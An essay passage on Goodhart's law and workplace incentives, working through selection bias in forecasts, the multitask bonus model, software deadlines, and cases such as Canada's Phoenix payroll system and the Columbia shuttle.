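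Large A/B tests probably avoid this problem because their errors have lighter tails than the true effects. Each result averages over many users, which makes its error close to normal, while Deng and colleagues found that the true effects have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A very large win is therefore likely to be mostly real. This reasoning doesn't carry over to forecasts that people type into a spreadsheet, which involve no such averaging. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarises a result by Azevedo and colleagues that heavy-tailed effects also favour testing many ideas with fewer users each. With light tails and few users, it can be better to put all of the users into one test.

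Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the errors are related to value. The numerator of the shrinkage factor is then var(value) plus the covariance of value and error, and this sum can be negative. If values have a standard deviation of 10, errors have a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is −0.6, the numerator is 100 − 120 = −20, so projects with higher scores have lower expected values.

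A client who hires whichever developer promises to finish soonest may be selecting for low skill. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) asked 104 professional developers to estimate programming tasks and then tested their skill. On the larger tasks, the least skilled developers gave the lowest and most over-optimistic estimates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for errors related to value and sort the possible results into four forms:

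| Form | What happens to value as selection gets harder | A case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | It rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative. | Value has a heavy tail and error a light one. |
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although score and value become uncorrelated among the top scores. | Both are normal, and value varies more than error. |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum. | Value has a light tail and unrelated errors a heavy one. |
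| Strong | It falls to its minimum. | Heavy-tailed errors are largest for the least valuable options. |

The labels differ from those of the 2024 paper, where "strong" also covers the case in which value only falls back to the average.

### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Statisticians have long known this pattern as regression to the mean. Very tall parents, for example, tend to have children who are shorter than they are. Some critics of the four-variant scheme think the regressional variant does not belong in it, because Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure, and the regularity in the twenty-feature example holds. A feature that scores 20 above average is worth about 10 above average, whether the company only reads the scores or uses them to choose what to build.

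Manheim and Garrabrant use a definition of Goodhart's law in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between goal and proxy collapse. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 across all features but only about 0.35 among the selected top 5%, so the scores are less help in telling those features apart. Strathern made a similar complaint about degree results.

The critics still seem right about what Goodhart meant. The correlation weakens only because the finalists' scores are close together. Each extra point of score still predicts an extra half point of value, and that is the relation the company would use for prediction.

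The variant is still useful because a company can use it to estimate how far results will fall short of honest forecasts. If the invoicing company's winning features earn an average of about 13,000 dollars a year less than forecast, luck is enough to explain the gap. If they keep falling short by 25,000, the company should look for another cause, such as people inflating the forecasts for features they want to build.

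## How effort moves to what is rewarded

Unlike choosing features by their forecasts, rewarding people for a feature count can change what each feature is worth, because they may then do different work. This is the multitask problem. The invoicing team would have it if its developers neglected to test the payment reminders because only features were rewarded. The developers need not be dishonest to skip the tests, since they are doing what the company rewards.

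The management scholar Steven Kerr described the pattern in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, with examples ranging from soldiers to orphanage directors. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a review of the economics of incentives, adds later cases. In one, the American retailer Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

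Gibbons says he is embarrassed that the classic economic model of incentives could not even express the idea in Kerr's title. The model used a single quantity, output, for everything the employer wanted apart from low wages, so a worker who produced more of it could not disappoint the employer. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) changed this by giving the worker several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

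### A bonus for features

The economist George Baker published a version of the model in 2002 that is easier to calculate with, and Gibbons sets out a simple form of it. Suppose the developers put effort a₁ into building features and effort a₂ into testing the reminders. The value of their work is:

value = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the value of one unit of effort on features and on testing. The company cannot observe this value in time to pay for it, so it pays for a measure that may weight the two tasks differently:

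measure = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The developers receive a salary s plus a bonus of b for each point of the measure. Effort costs them ½a₁² + ½a₂², so each further unit of effort on a task is more tiring than the one before. Luck affects value and the measure too, but it drops out of the calculation because Gibbons assumes that both sides care only about averages.

The developers choose the effort that makes their pay, minus the cost of their effort, as large as possible. One more unit of effort on features earns them bg₁ and costs them a₁, so they stop when the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to testing:

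a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂

Neither f₁ nor f₂ appears in these formulas. How the developers divide their effort depends entirely on what the company measures.

The company and the developers together gain the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Pay does not affect this surplus, because whatever the company pays, the developers receive. Putting the chosen efforts into the surplus gives:

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

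where |g|² means g₁² + g₂². The surplus is largest when the bonus rate is:

b* = f·g / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

θ is the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows from the same point. With the best possible bonus, the surplus is ½|f|² cos² θ, compared with ½|f|² if the company could pay for value directly. The bonus therefore achieves a share cos² θ of the attainable surplus, and the rest, sin² θ, is lost. Nothing is lost when the arrows point the same way, because the measure then weights the tasks in the same proportions as value does. If the arrows are at right angles, a bonus is useless and the best rate is zero.

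Suppose a unit of testing is worth three times as much as a unit of feature-building, so f = (1, 3), and the company counts only features, so g = (1, 0). The angle between f and g is about 72 degrees. At the best bonus rate, which is 1, the developers put one unit of effort into features and none into testing, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½. If the company could pay for value, they would put one unit into features and three into testing, for a value of 10 at a cost of 5. The best bonus on features therefore yields a surplus of ½, a tenth of the surplus from paying for value.

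A higher bonus does not help. At a rate of 2, the developers build twice as many features, but their effort costs four times as much. The features are then worth 2 and the effort costs 2, so the surplus falls to zero. Changing the measure makes much more difference:

| What the company measures | g | Best bonus rate | Effort on features and testing | Surplus, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
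| Both, weighted equally | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Testing only | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 and 3 | 4.5 |
| Both, weighted as in value | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 3 | 5 |

Paying only for testing does surprisingly well because the model adds the two kinds of work, whereas in reality testing is worth little if there is nothing to test. The table also leaves out the usual reason for counting features, which is that managers can see them more easily than careful testing.

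Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the common confusion between a good measure and one that is closely correlated with value. The correlation may exist only because the same luck affects both. For example, a company's earnings and share price both rise in a boom, but managers who earn bonuses on this year's earnings may still neglect work that would raise the share price later. This is close to the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

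### When tasks compete for the same hours

In the calculation so far, the bonus on features takes no effort away from testing, because the developers work only for money and would do no testing without the bonus either. Gibbons notes that his cost formula rules out tasks that compete for a worker's attention, though such competition may be important in practice.

When the working week is fixed, features and testing compete for time again. Suppose the developers have ten hours, and the values per hour are still 1 for features and 3 for testing. If they split the time evenly, they produce 5 + 15 = 20 units of value. If a bonus leads them to spend all ten hours on features, they build twice as many features but produce only 10 units, half the value.

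Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do a certain amount for a fixed wage. If the invoicing developers would willingly work ten hours and split them evenly, a bonus on features would have to get them to spend twenty hours on features just to get back to a value of 20, and they would want to be paid for the extra ten.

Competition between tasks is often only partial. Suppose that for every extra unit of effort on features, the developers withdraw k units from testing they would otherwise have done out of professional pride. The company gains f₁ and loses kf₂. If it can measure feature work exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate on features reduces to:

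b* = f₁ − kf₂

With f = (1, 3), the best rate is 1 if feature work takes nothing from testing (k = 0), 0.7 if k is a tenth, and zero if k is a third. If k is larger than a third, the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean fining developers for each feature. They could avoid the fine by building less, so in practice the company should pay no bonus, even though it can count features perfectly. Because the company cannot measure testing, it can use pay to encourage testing only by paying less for features.

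The formula can also support a bonus. If building features shows developers where the reminders fail, so that the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative and the best rate is above 1. A company deciding whether to reward features therefore needs to know what work its developers would drop to build them, as well as how accurate the count is.

When effort on two tasks, such as building features and testing, is fully interchangeable, developers move all their effort to whichever task pays more per hour, however small the difference. To keep them doing both, the company must reward both equally. If it cannot reward testing at all, it must not reward features either.

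### Completion dates and fixed pay

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this reasoning to delivery dates. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction. They attribute the difference to commercial buildings being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and check the quality of the work. A homeowner who cannot do this has reason to fear that a builder in a hurry will neglect the details.

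Suppose unmeasured attention to the job is essential, so that without it the work is worth nothing however quickly the builder finishes. They prove that, even if the builder does not mind financial risk, the best contract that pays in proportion to the measure has a rate of zero, which makes it a fixed wage. If there is any reward for speed, the builder gives all their attention to speed, which makes the job worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder willingly works a normal amount and divides that effort as the client asks.

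The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the job becomes worthless. The tenth feature of an invoicing program is probably worth something even if nobody has tested it carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention another plausible reason for the missing clauses: homeowners often change the design during the work, which would cancel any agreed date.

The other important assumption is that people on fixed pay will divide their time as their employer prefers. In *Steve McConnell on Better Practices* (2009), an interview in the book *Beautiful Teams*, the software development writer describes a company that made special-effects software for films. Its president complained that his engineers loved the technology and did not care whether they ever released it. McConnell at first took the president for a typical businessman with no feeling for his staff, but came to agree with him after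 extensive interviews. A release target might well have helped that company, since an unreleased program earns nothing. The story is only one consultant's recollection, but it shows that taking a reward away may move effort to whatever the staff enjoy rather than to what customers need.

Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the model recommends. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on makers of electronic components. Some of these companies employed their own salespeople, some used independent agents, and many did both. The best predictor of whether a company used its own employees was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that employees can work under weaker incentives, which leaves them time for things like maintaining customers' goodwill.

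Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. Franchisees who ran a McDonald's or Burger King restaurant kept at least 90% of its sales after royalties, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Franchisees also had a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, so they had less reason to neglect that value to raise this month's sales. These comparisons of how companies choose to pay people are consistent with the model, but they don't measure how much value a badly chosen bonus destroys.

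Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks. One developer can build features for a bonus while another tests them for a steadier wage. Robert Austin, who later studied performance measurement in software work, went further and advised managers to use such measures for information instead of rewards.

All these calculations concern pay that rises steadily with the measure. A bonus that developers receive only if they finish by 30 June creates further problems because they lose all of it by finishing a day late.

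### Programmers with different objectives

*Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974) reports the best-known experiment on software teams. Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, and his colleague Schulman gave five teams the same program to write. They told each team to do its best on a different objective, then ranked all five teams on every objective. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and two teams tied on programming time.

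| What the team was to aim for | Memory use | Readable output | Readable program | Few statements | Programming time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least memory | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Most readable output | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Most readable program | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest statements | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Least programming time | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Four teams came first on their own objective and the fifth came second. Random rankings would produce a result at least this good less than 1% of the time, so the pattern is hard to explain by luck. But each objective had only one team, so any single rank might reflect the skill of that team's members.

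The team that aimed for speed finished first, but its program was the hardest to read. Poor readability would matter to the invoicing company if other developers had to maintain the program for years. The objectives did not always conflict, though. The team that aimed for readable output also wrote the most readable program, and the team that aimed for few statements came second on memory use. These are examples of a negative k, where work towards one objective helps with another.

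Weinberg and Schulman gave the teams goals but did not pay them by results, so their experiment does not test the effect of bonuses. It suggests that a clear instruction may be enough to shift effort. If so, a company that drops its bonus for features but still announces every Monday how many are finished might find that its engineers still neglect testing.

In a later experiment, Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett (*The Impact of Goals on Software Project Management*, 1999) asked people to manage a simulated software project by making its planning and staffing decisions. One group had goals for cost and schedule, and the other had goals for quality and schedule. The group with a quality goal hired more staff in the later stages, assigned a larger share of them to quality assurance (finding and preventing defects), and ended with higher quality. The group with a cost goal made smaller adjustments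 to cost and ended with lower cost.

The cost group was also more willing to postpone completion, even though finishing on schedule was one of its two goals. People with more than one target may give up part of one to meet another. Adding a cost target to the invoicing company's date target could therefore make a late release more likely.

The experiment is stronger evidence about managers' decisions than about software quality, because the players did not write a program and the simulation determined how their decisions affected cost and quality. People hired late in a real project might also take longer to become useful than the simulation assumes. But the players' decisions were consistent with those of Weinberg and Schulman's teams 25 years earlier. In both experiments, people largely achieved the goals they were given.

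### Piece rates and quality

Factories offer better evidence on the effect of money, because a researcher can change workers' pay and count what they make. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018) describes an experiment in which Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for each item, known as a piece rate, and recorded the quantity and quality of their output. The data cover 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations.

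The results depended on how the workers were already paid. Workers who normally earned a flat wage produced much more under the bonus, but the quality of their work fell sharply, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Workers who normally earned a piece rate produced only slightly more, and their quality did not change. Their quality may have held steady because they had already cut back on it long before the experiment began.

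Software developers mostly earn salaries, so they are more like the workers on flat wages. A bonus for features might not lower quality as much as bonuses did in these factories, because a developer may have to fix a feature's defects next month, while a factory worker may never see a faulty item again.

The economist Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that switched from hourly wages to piece rates, paying workers for each car windscreen they installed. He reported in 2000 that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this gain came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from changes in who worked there, since piece rates attract fast workers. Quality was not a serious problem, because a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon and the company knew who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it in unpaid time and pay for the glass.

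Safelite measured both speed and quality, which in the model's terms kept the angle between measure and value small. Gibbons regards the case as an exception that proves Kerr's rule, because few jobs are so narrowly defined and so easy to monitor. Software work rarely fits that description. For example, a defect in the payment reminders might appear a year later, after three other developers have changed the same code.

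Piece rates can even improve quality that nobody has promised to reward. *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List, 2015) reports this result from laboratory and field experiments in which workers did not know how closely their employer could check their work. It concludes that workers took a piece rate as a sign that the employer was good at checking, since an employer who was bad at it would be unlikely to risk offering one. This effect seems likely to fade once workers learn that nobody is checking. Developers on a long project have plenty of time to learn this, so the result is probably a better guide to short jobs.

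### Promotion for launches

A promotion at a software company is often worth more than any bonus tied to features. According to people who worked at Google, launching something new improved an engineer's chances of promotion much more than maintaining an existing product did.

In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), Michael Lynch describes how seeking promotion changed his work during his four years as a software engineer at Google. A committee of senior colleagues who did not know him decided on his promotion from a written file. He had spent much of his time fixing and testing an old system, and the committee turned him down because the file did not show enough impact. He then began dropping tasks that would not help his case. He also lowered his standard for code. Before, the team had to be able to maintain it for years, but now it only had to last until his promotion.

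Noam Bardin ran the navigation app Waze and stayed for more than seven years after Google bought it. When he left in 2021, he wrote that a promotion affected an employee's income more than a product's growth did, so people chose which product to work on partly by their chances of promotion.

Lynch's account fits the model closely. His testing was valuable but hard to see in a file, so he spent less time on it. This is also an example of what Kerr called an emphasis on highly visible behaviours. The committee used no formula and could have credited maintenance, but it depended on evidence that engineers could put on paper. Replacing a numerical target with human judgement does not remove the problem if the judges see only part of the work.

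Rewards can also differ from stated aims in a company that does not single out launches for reward. Scott Berkun, who interviewed McConnell and had worked at Microsoft, recalled that the company talked constantly about teams and gave them shirts and trips, but based raises, bonuses and promotions on individual performance. McConnell had seen the same thing elsewhere. A handful of his clients did reward whole teams, though he thought it was an open question whether this worked.

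In May 2022 Google announced a new review system called Googler Reviews and Development. It replaced two full performance reviews a year with one, though employees could still be promoted twice a year. The main aim was to reduce the time people spent on reviews, so the change is little evidence of whether Google accepted the criticism of launches or whether engineers now do more maintenance.

The evidence for this case is thin. Lynch and Bardin had both decided to leave, and people who were happy with the system had less reason to write about it. Lynch can explain why he stopped fixing old code, but he can't say how many of his colleagues did the same. The many products that Google has launched and later closed, which critics often cite, are weak evidence of bad incentives. A company that tried many ideas and sensibly dropped the failures would also close many products, and most tested features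 fail to improve their metric, even at companies that choose them carefully.

Google could test the claim with its own records by comparing how much maintenance work its engineers do in the months before and after a promotion decision. If promotion draws effort towards launches, maintenance work should fall as the decision approaches and recover afterwards. It should change much less among engineers who are not seeking promotion.

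## Fixed dates and what is cut to meet them

A bonus for each feature always gives a team some reason to finish one more, whereas a team loses the whole bonus for meeting a fixed date if it is even a day late. Suppose that releasing ten features by 30 June earns the invoicing team an extra 100,000 dollars in next year's budget, and that each week of delay costs the company and its customers 3,000 dollars in benefits. Releasing one day late would then cost the company and its customers about 430 dollars, but it would cost the team 100,000 dollars.

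When the reward for shipping drops sharply at a fixed date, a team has a strong reason just before that date to save a day, even if doing so causes thousands of dollars of damage. Once the team has missed the date, it gains nothing by releasing days late rather than months late. The larger the drop in reward compared with the real drop in value that day, the more the date distorts the work.

### Two weeks left and four weeks of work

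On 16 June, the team has built eight features and has four weeks of work left. The last two features need a week each. Testing the payment reminders would take another week, and so would tidying the code that all the features share. New developers would need most of the two remaining weeks just to learn the code.

The team could test and tidy the code, release eight features on 30 June and add the last two two weeks later. Those two are minor, so the delay would cost users only about 500 dollars a week.

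If the team cuts testing and code cleanup instead, it can release all ten features on time, but the untested payment reminders may go to customers who have already paid. If there were a one-in-three chance of this, and it would cost $60,000 in lost subscriptions and support, the expected cost would be $20,000.

The team could also skip only the tidying, which would save one week but still leave the release a week late. If nobody tidies the code later, future changes will take longer, at a cost of 5,000 dollars. Finally, the team could do all the work and delay the release to 14 July.

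| Choice | Release date | Features released | Average loss of value, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut testing and tidying | 30 June | 10 | 25,000 |
| Skip only the tidying | 7 July | 10 | 8,000 |
| Slip | 14 July | 10 | 6,000 |
| Postpone two features | 30 June | 8 | 1,000 |

The team gets the extra budget only if it makes the choice that loses the most value. Two times in three, the reminders will work anyway, and the employer will see that the team met its target. The team may then conclude that the testing was unnecessary and skip it again next year.

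If the employer had fixed the date but not the number of features, the team could also have met the target by postponing two features. With both fixed, the team can cut only quality, and poor quality is harder to see on 30 June than a missing feature.

### Shortcuts under time pressure

Robert Austin modelled this problem in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). In his model, developers care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. When a task turns out to be harder than expected, they can take a shortcut that their manager will not notice.

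Austin shows that adding slack to the estimate, the usual remedy, does not always protect quality. If almost everyone can meet a generous deadline, the few developers with unexpectedly hard tasks will stand out if they are late, so they still have a reason to take shortcuts. Very tight deadlines can remove that reason, because being late does little harm to a developer's career when most colleagues are late too. Austin also recommends that managers keep the deadline separate from their own estimate of when the work will be finished.

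The result about tight deadlines holds only if managers tolerate lateness. An impossible date would not protect the reminders if the team still lost $100,000 by missing it. Austin's paper is also purely theoretical.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among the studies that measured results, seven found that time pressure made work more efficient, two found that it helped only up to a point, and two found that it made work less efficient. Nine found that it lowered quality, and three found that it raised it.

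This count is only a rough guide, because it includes weak results. In one of the nine studies that found lower quality, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 40% of the time. Two of the three exceptions were weaker still. The count also doesn't show how much quality fell.

In an experiment on manual testing, people under time pressure found fewer defects each but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates. The invoicing team might therefore do better to have several developers test the reminders for a day each than to have one developer test them all week.

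Not all work can be hurried like this. In another experiment, people writing database queries worked no faster under time pressure and got fewer right, apparently because they had no good way to speed up.

A case study at a telecommunications company traced 40% of defects to time pressure. Time pressure was behind 70% of the defects involving wrong or inefficient algorithms, but 17% of those involving missing or wrong functions. This fits the idea that hurried developers save time where others are less likely to notice, though algorithms may also be harder to write in a hurry.

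Kuutila and colleagues also found that most of the models companies use for planning assume a shorter schedule increases total effort, while most measurements suggest that pressure reduces it. This may be partly because the measurements often end with the project, so they leave out the later work caused by skipping reviews, tests and documentation.

According to the review, time pressure usually starts with an estimate that was too low. A client who chooses the supplier that promises the earliest date is therefore likely to get a team that soon runs short of time.

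### The last week of the budget year

A deadline can also rush the decision to start a project. Most American federal agencies lose any discretionary money they have not committed by 30 September, when the budget year ends. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week as in an average week during the rest of the year.

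In an earlier version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) quote a former purchasing officer on the West Coast. He recalled that a colleague on the East Coast, where the budget year had just ended, would call him at nine in the evening every 30 September to ask if he could spend some money in his remaining three hours. Spending on small contracts in the Pacific time zone rose by 75% on the last day of the budget year.

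In Liebman and Mahoney's model of the rush, agencies hold money back early in the year in case they need it later. By September, they have no other use for what remains, so they buy things that are worth less than they cost. Their contract staff also have less time for each purchase.

The researchers checked whether quality suffered using official ratings of 686 large IT projects worth $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week had at least 2.3 times the odds of a lower rating. *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that 25.79% of last-week projects had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 3.04% of the others.

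Those percentages probably give more weight to expensive projects, as the main comparison in the 2013 version did. When that version counted every project equally, 10.6% of last-week projects and 5.7% of the others fell into the two lowest of five rating bands. The difference is still considerable, but a few expensive failures seem to account for much of the larger gap in the weighted figures.

The ratings combine cost, timeliness and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. A well-run project that nobody needed could score well, so the study is stronger evidence that agencies manage rushed purchases badly than that they buy useless systems.

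The Department of Justice may carry unspent IT money into the next year, and its projects showed no drop in quality at the end of the year. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one agency and few contracts. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulation, letting agencies keep unspent money for one extra month would achieve 41% of the benefit of letting them keep it for good, and four months would achieve 90%. The rush would not simply move to the new date, because agencies could also draw on the next year's budget and spend the old money gradually.

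### Phoenix

The Canadian government's payroll project used every shortcut available to the invoicing team. In 2009 the government decided to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year, largely by employing fewer pay advisers. The Treasury Board, which approves government spending, allowed 155 million for the new software, later known as Phoenix. In 2012 the contractor, IBM, said the software would cost 274 million.

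According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the executives in charge made the project fit the budget, and the responsible department did not consider asking for more money. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including one for processing retroactive pay. They also assigned fewer people, decided not to test some functions, and shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

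The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for the launch and found that Phoenix lacked 30 of them. Of the other 81, 20% had failed a test that the department never repeated. The department also never tested the system as a whole.

Public Services and Procurement Canada had planned to try Phoenix, the federal government's new pay system, in a single department first. In June 2015 the project's executives cancelled this pilot because the software was unstable and had major defects, and postponing the pilot would have delayed the launch. They also had no plan to upgrade the commercial software on which Phoenix ran, although the vendor expected to stop supporting that version in 2018.

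There were many warnings before the Phoenix pay system launched. In July 2015, each adviser at the new central pay office could handle about 150 employees' files, down from an average of 184 before the reorganisation. The plan assumed that each would handle at least 400 once Phoenix was running. In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported serious concerns, including failed and incomplete tests. Two weeks before the launch, the consulting company Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and keeping the old system running in parallel.

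The executives assured their deputy minister that everything was ready, and Phoenix went live in two stages, on 24 February and 21 April 2016. A year later, about half of the employees it served had an error in their pay. By the end of June 2017, the government had underpaid or overpaid them by a total of more than 520 million dollars. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight" and concluded that it had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars.

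The date was only partly to blame. The executives made many of the largest cuts nearly four years before the launch, because of the budget. The date's influence is clearest in the cancelled pilot and the decision to go ahead in February despite the warnings.

Officials had reasons not to wait. They told other departments that they lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system going, and that the next chance to launch might be a long way off. The government had helped create the adviser shortage by replacing about 1,200 adviser positions with 550 while Phoenix was still unfinished. A year's delay would also have postponed 70 million dollars in expected savings. But the failure cost far more than that, so waiting would probably have been cheaper if the department had used the time to test and repair the system.

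Canada is now preparing to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System*, a 2026 audit, found that officials were managing the project in a way that could produce accurate and timely pay. It also found that the government had been slow to simplify its pay rules. To avoid delay, the department was adding custom software to handle the old rules. That software will cost at least 4 million dollars a year.

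The government had planned to complete the change by 2034. In January 2026, after the period covered by the audit, the department shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for so long. The Auditor General warned that the department would need to watch for the risks of a shorter schedule.

This is a better reason for an earlier date than wanting to meet a target, and the project was still in its planning phase. But moving faster leaves less time to learn from the first departments before the others follow. The department must also clear old errors first. In September 2025, more than 233,000 pay transactions were still in the backlog, and any that remain could carry errors into the new system.

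### Columbia and the space station date

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines whether a deadline more than a year away had affected how managers dealt with foam.

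NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station programme was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The date was realistic when NASA approved it in 2001. By late summer 2002, after several delays, meeting it would have required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months.

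NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the target date. Monthly briefings to the head of the agency focused on how many spare days remained in the schedule. To recover time, managers reduced some tests, scheduled more tasks in parallel and planned work over the holidays. By December 2002, they expected to be one or two months late, but they kept the target.

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. Managers classified the problem as less serious than in every previous case they knew of, and launched two more missions, the second of which was Columbia's last, before the engineers' analysis was due.

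The Board concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes. A strong alternative explanation is that managers had come to see foam loss as a maintenance problem, because shuttles had lost foam for two decades and landed safely. They might have made the same decision without a deadline. The evidence that the schedule reduced testing and used up spare time is much stronger than the evidence that it caused the accident.

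The case also shows that Austin's argument about tight deadlines depends on people being willing to say when a date is impossible. NASA's date was almost certainly out of reach, but people kept taking risks to meet it. According to the Board, managers praised staff for each spare day they found, and nobody wanted to be the one to say the date couldn't be met.

### What deadlines are good for

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called schedules essential tools and wrote that aggressive ones are often a sign of a healthy institution. NASA had to launch parts of the space station in a fixed order, fit its flights around Russian ones and bring each crew home within about 180 days. Hundreds of people could not have coordinated this without shared dates. The Board advised NASA to keep reviewing whether the extra risk of meeting a date was acceptable.

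Deadlines also discourage people from putting work off. Liebman and Mahoney warned in their own proposal that officials who can keep unspent money may procrastinate, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested the effect of deadlines in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In one study, students had to write three papers for a course. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own, with a penalty for missing them. Many who chose their own set dates before the end of the course, evidently because they expected to need the pressure, although later dates would have given them more freedom. The class with evenly spaced deadlines still earned better grades.

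In a second study, the researchers paid students to find errors in three texts and fined them for lateness. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays. Those with a single deadline at the end did worst on both, and those who chose their own dates came in between.

These results support several early deadlines more than one final date such as 30 June. The researchers also graded the papers and counted the errors found, so students could not gain by doing careless work on time, whereas the invoicing team can because nobody checks its testing. Still, there is some evidence that intermediate dates help software teams. Kuutila and colleagues describe a survey of project teams in which time pressure at first improved teamwork and then harmed it. The harm disappeared in teams whose leaders paced the work well, for instance with interim milestones.

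A date can also keep a project small. Developers with unlimited time may polish a feature well beyond what anyone needs, or continue a project they should abandon. In one experiment in the review, people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled software project.

Perhaps the best argument for a release date is that only users can show whether a product has value. Most tested features fail to improve their target metric, so a team that builds features for another six months before releasing any will probably waste much of that time. If the invoicing team releases eight features on 30 June, it can start to learn whether small firms get paid sooner.

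The argument for releasing early supports letting some users try a working product, which a company can do without promising ten features to everyone. The argument is much weaker when a failure would seriously harm users. A payroll department can't experiment on 290,000 people's wages, but it can learn from a pilot that runs beside the old system. The executives who cancelled the Phoenix pilot to protect the launch date gave up the early release that would have taught them most.

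Sometimes lateness itself destroys value. Toys that arrive in January have missed Christmas, and a spacecraft that misses its launch window for Mars must wait about two years for the next one. Canada faces a similar deadline with Phoenix, the government's ageing payroll system, because the supplier could stop supporting the underlying software as early as 2036. If the replacement, Dayforce, isn't ready by then, the government may have to maintain Phoenix without that support.

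Suppose a new tax law takes effect on 1 July, and small firms can't issue valid invoices without the team's tenth feature. Each week of delay might cost 30,000 dollars as customers leave for other software. A two-week delay would cost 60,000, more than twice the average cost of releasing everything untested. The team would do better than either by building the tenth feature, testing the reminders, and leaving the ninth feature and the tidying until July.

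## Milestones declared met and progress reports that mislead

A team that can't finish its work by the deadline can still report that it has. In the invoicing team's target, "released" could mean that every customer has the ten features, that twenty volunteers have them, or that the code is waiting for an app store's approval. Under the last meaning, the team can meet the milestone before any customer has the features.

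### Changing what counts as done

Suppose a release must pass 50 checks and passes 45. Moving the five failed checks to a "second phase" raises the pass rate from 90% to 100% without fixing any faults. The executives in charge of Phoenix made their launch easier to achieve in much the same way, by removing or postponing more than 100 functions. A project plan can also mislead if the client accepts a release subject to a list of forty faults and a manager records the acceptance but leaves out the list.

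A team is sometimes right to change a milestone's definition. If it learns in April that no customer wants the tenth feature, it should drop that feature. But it needs to tell the people who rely on the milestone in time, so that sales staff, for example, can plan a launch around eight features instead of embarrassing themselves by advertising ten.

Many software teams write a "definition of done", a list of conditions that every piece of work must meet. Writing the list before work starts makes later changes to it easier to notice, but this helps less if the team also judges whether its own work meets the conditions. One way to address this is to have someone outside the team do the acceptance checks.

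### Lies, optimism and lost warnings

Reports that people distort to suit their own aims are examples of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Deliberate errors favour the person reporting and tend to grow with the reward, whereas chance errors in a forecast are as likely to affect one feature as another.

In South Carolina, the utility company SCANA was building two nuclear reactors that had to be running by the end of 2020 to earn more than a billion dollars in tax credits. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, executives told investors that the project was on track when they knew it was far behind. SCANA abandoned the reactors in 2017, and its former chief executive went to prison for fraud.

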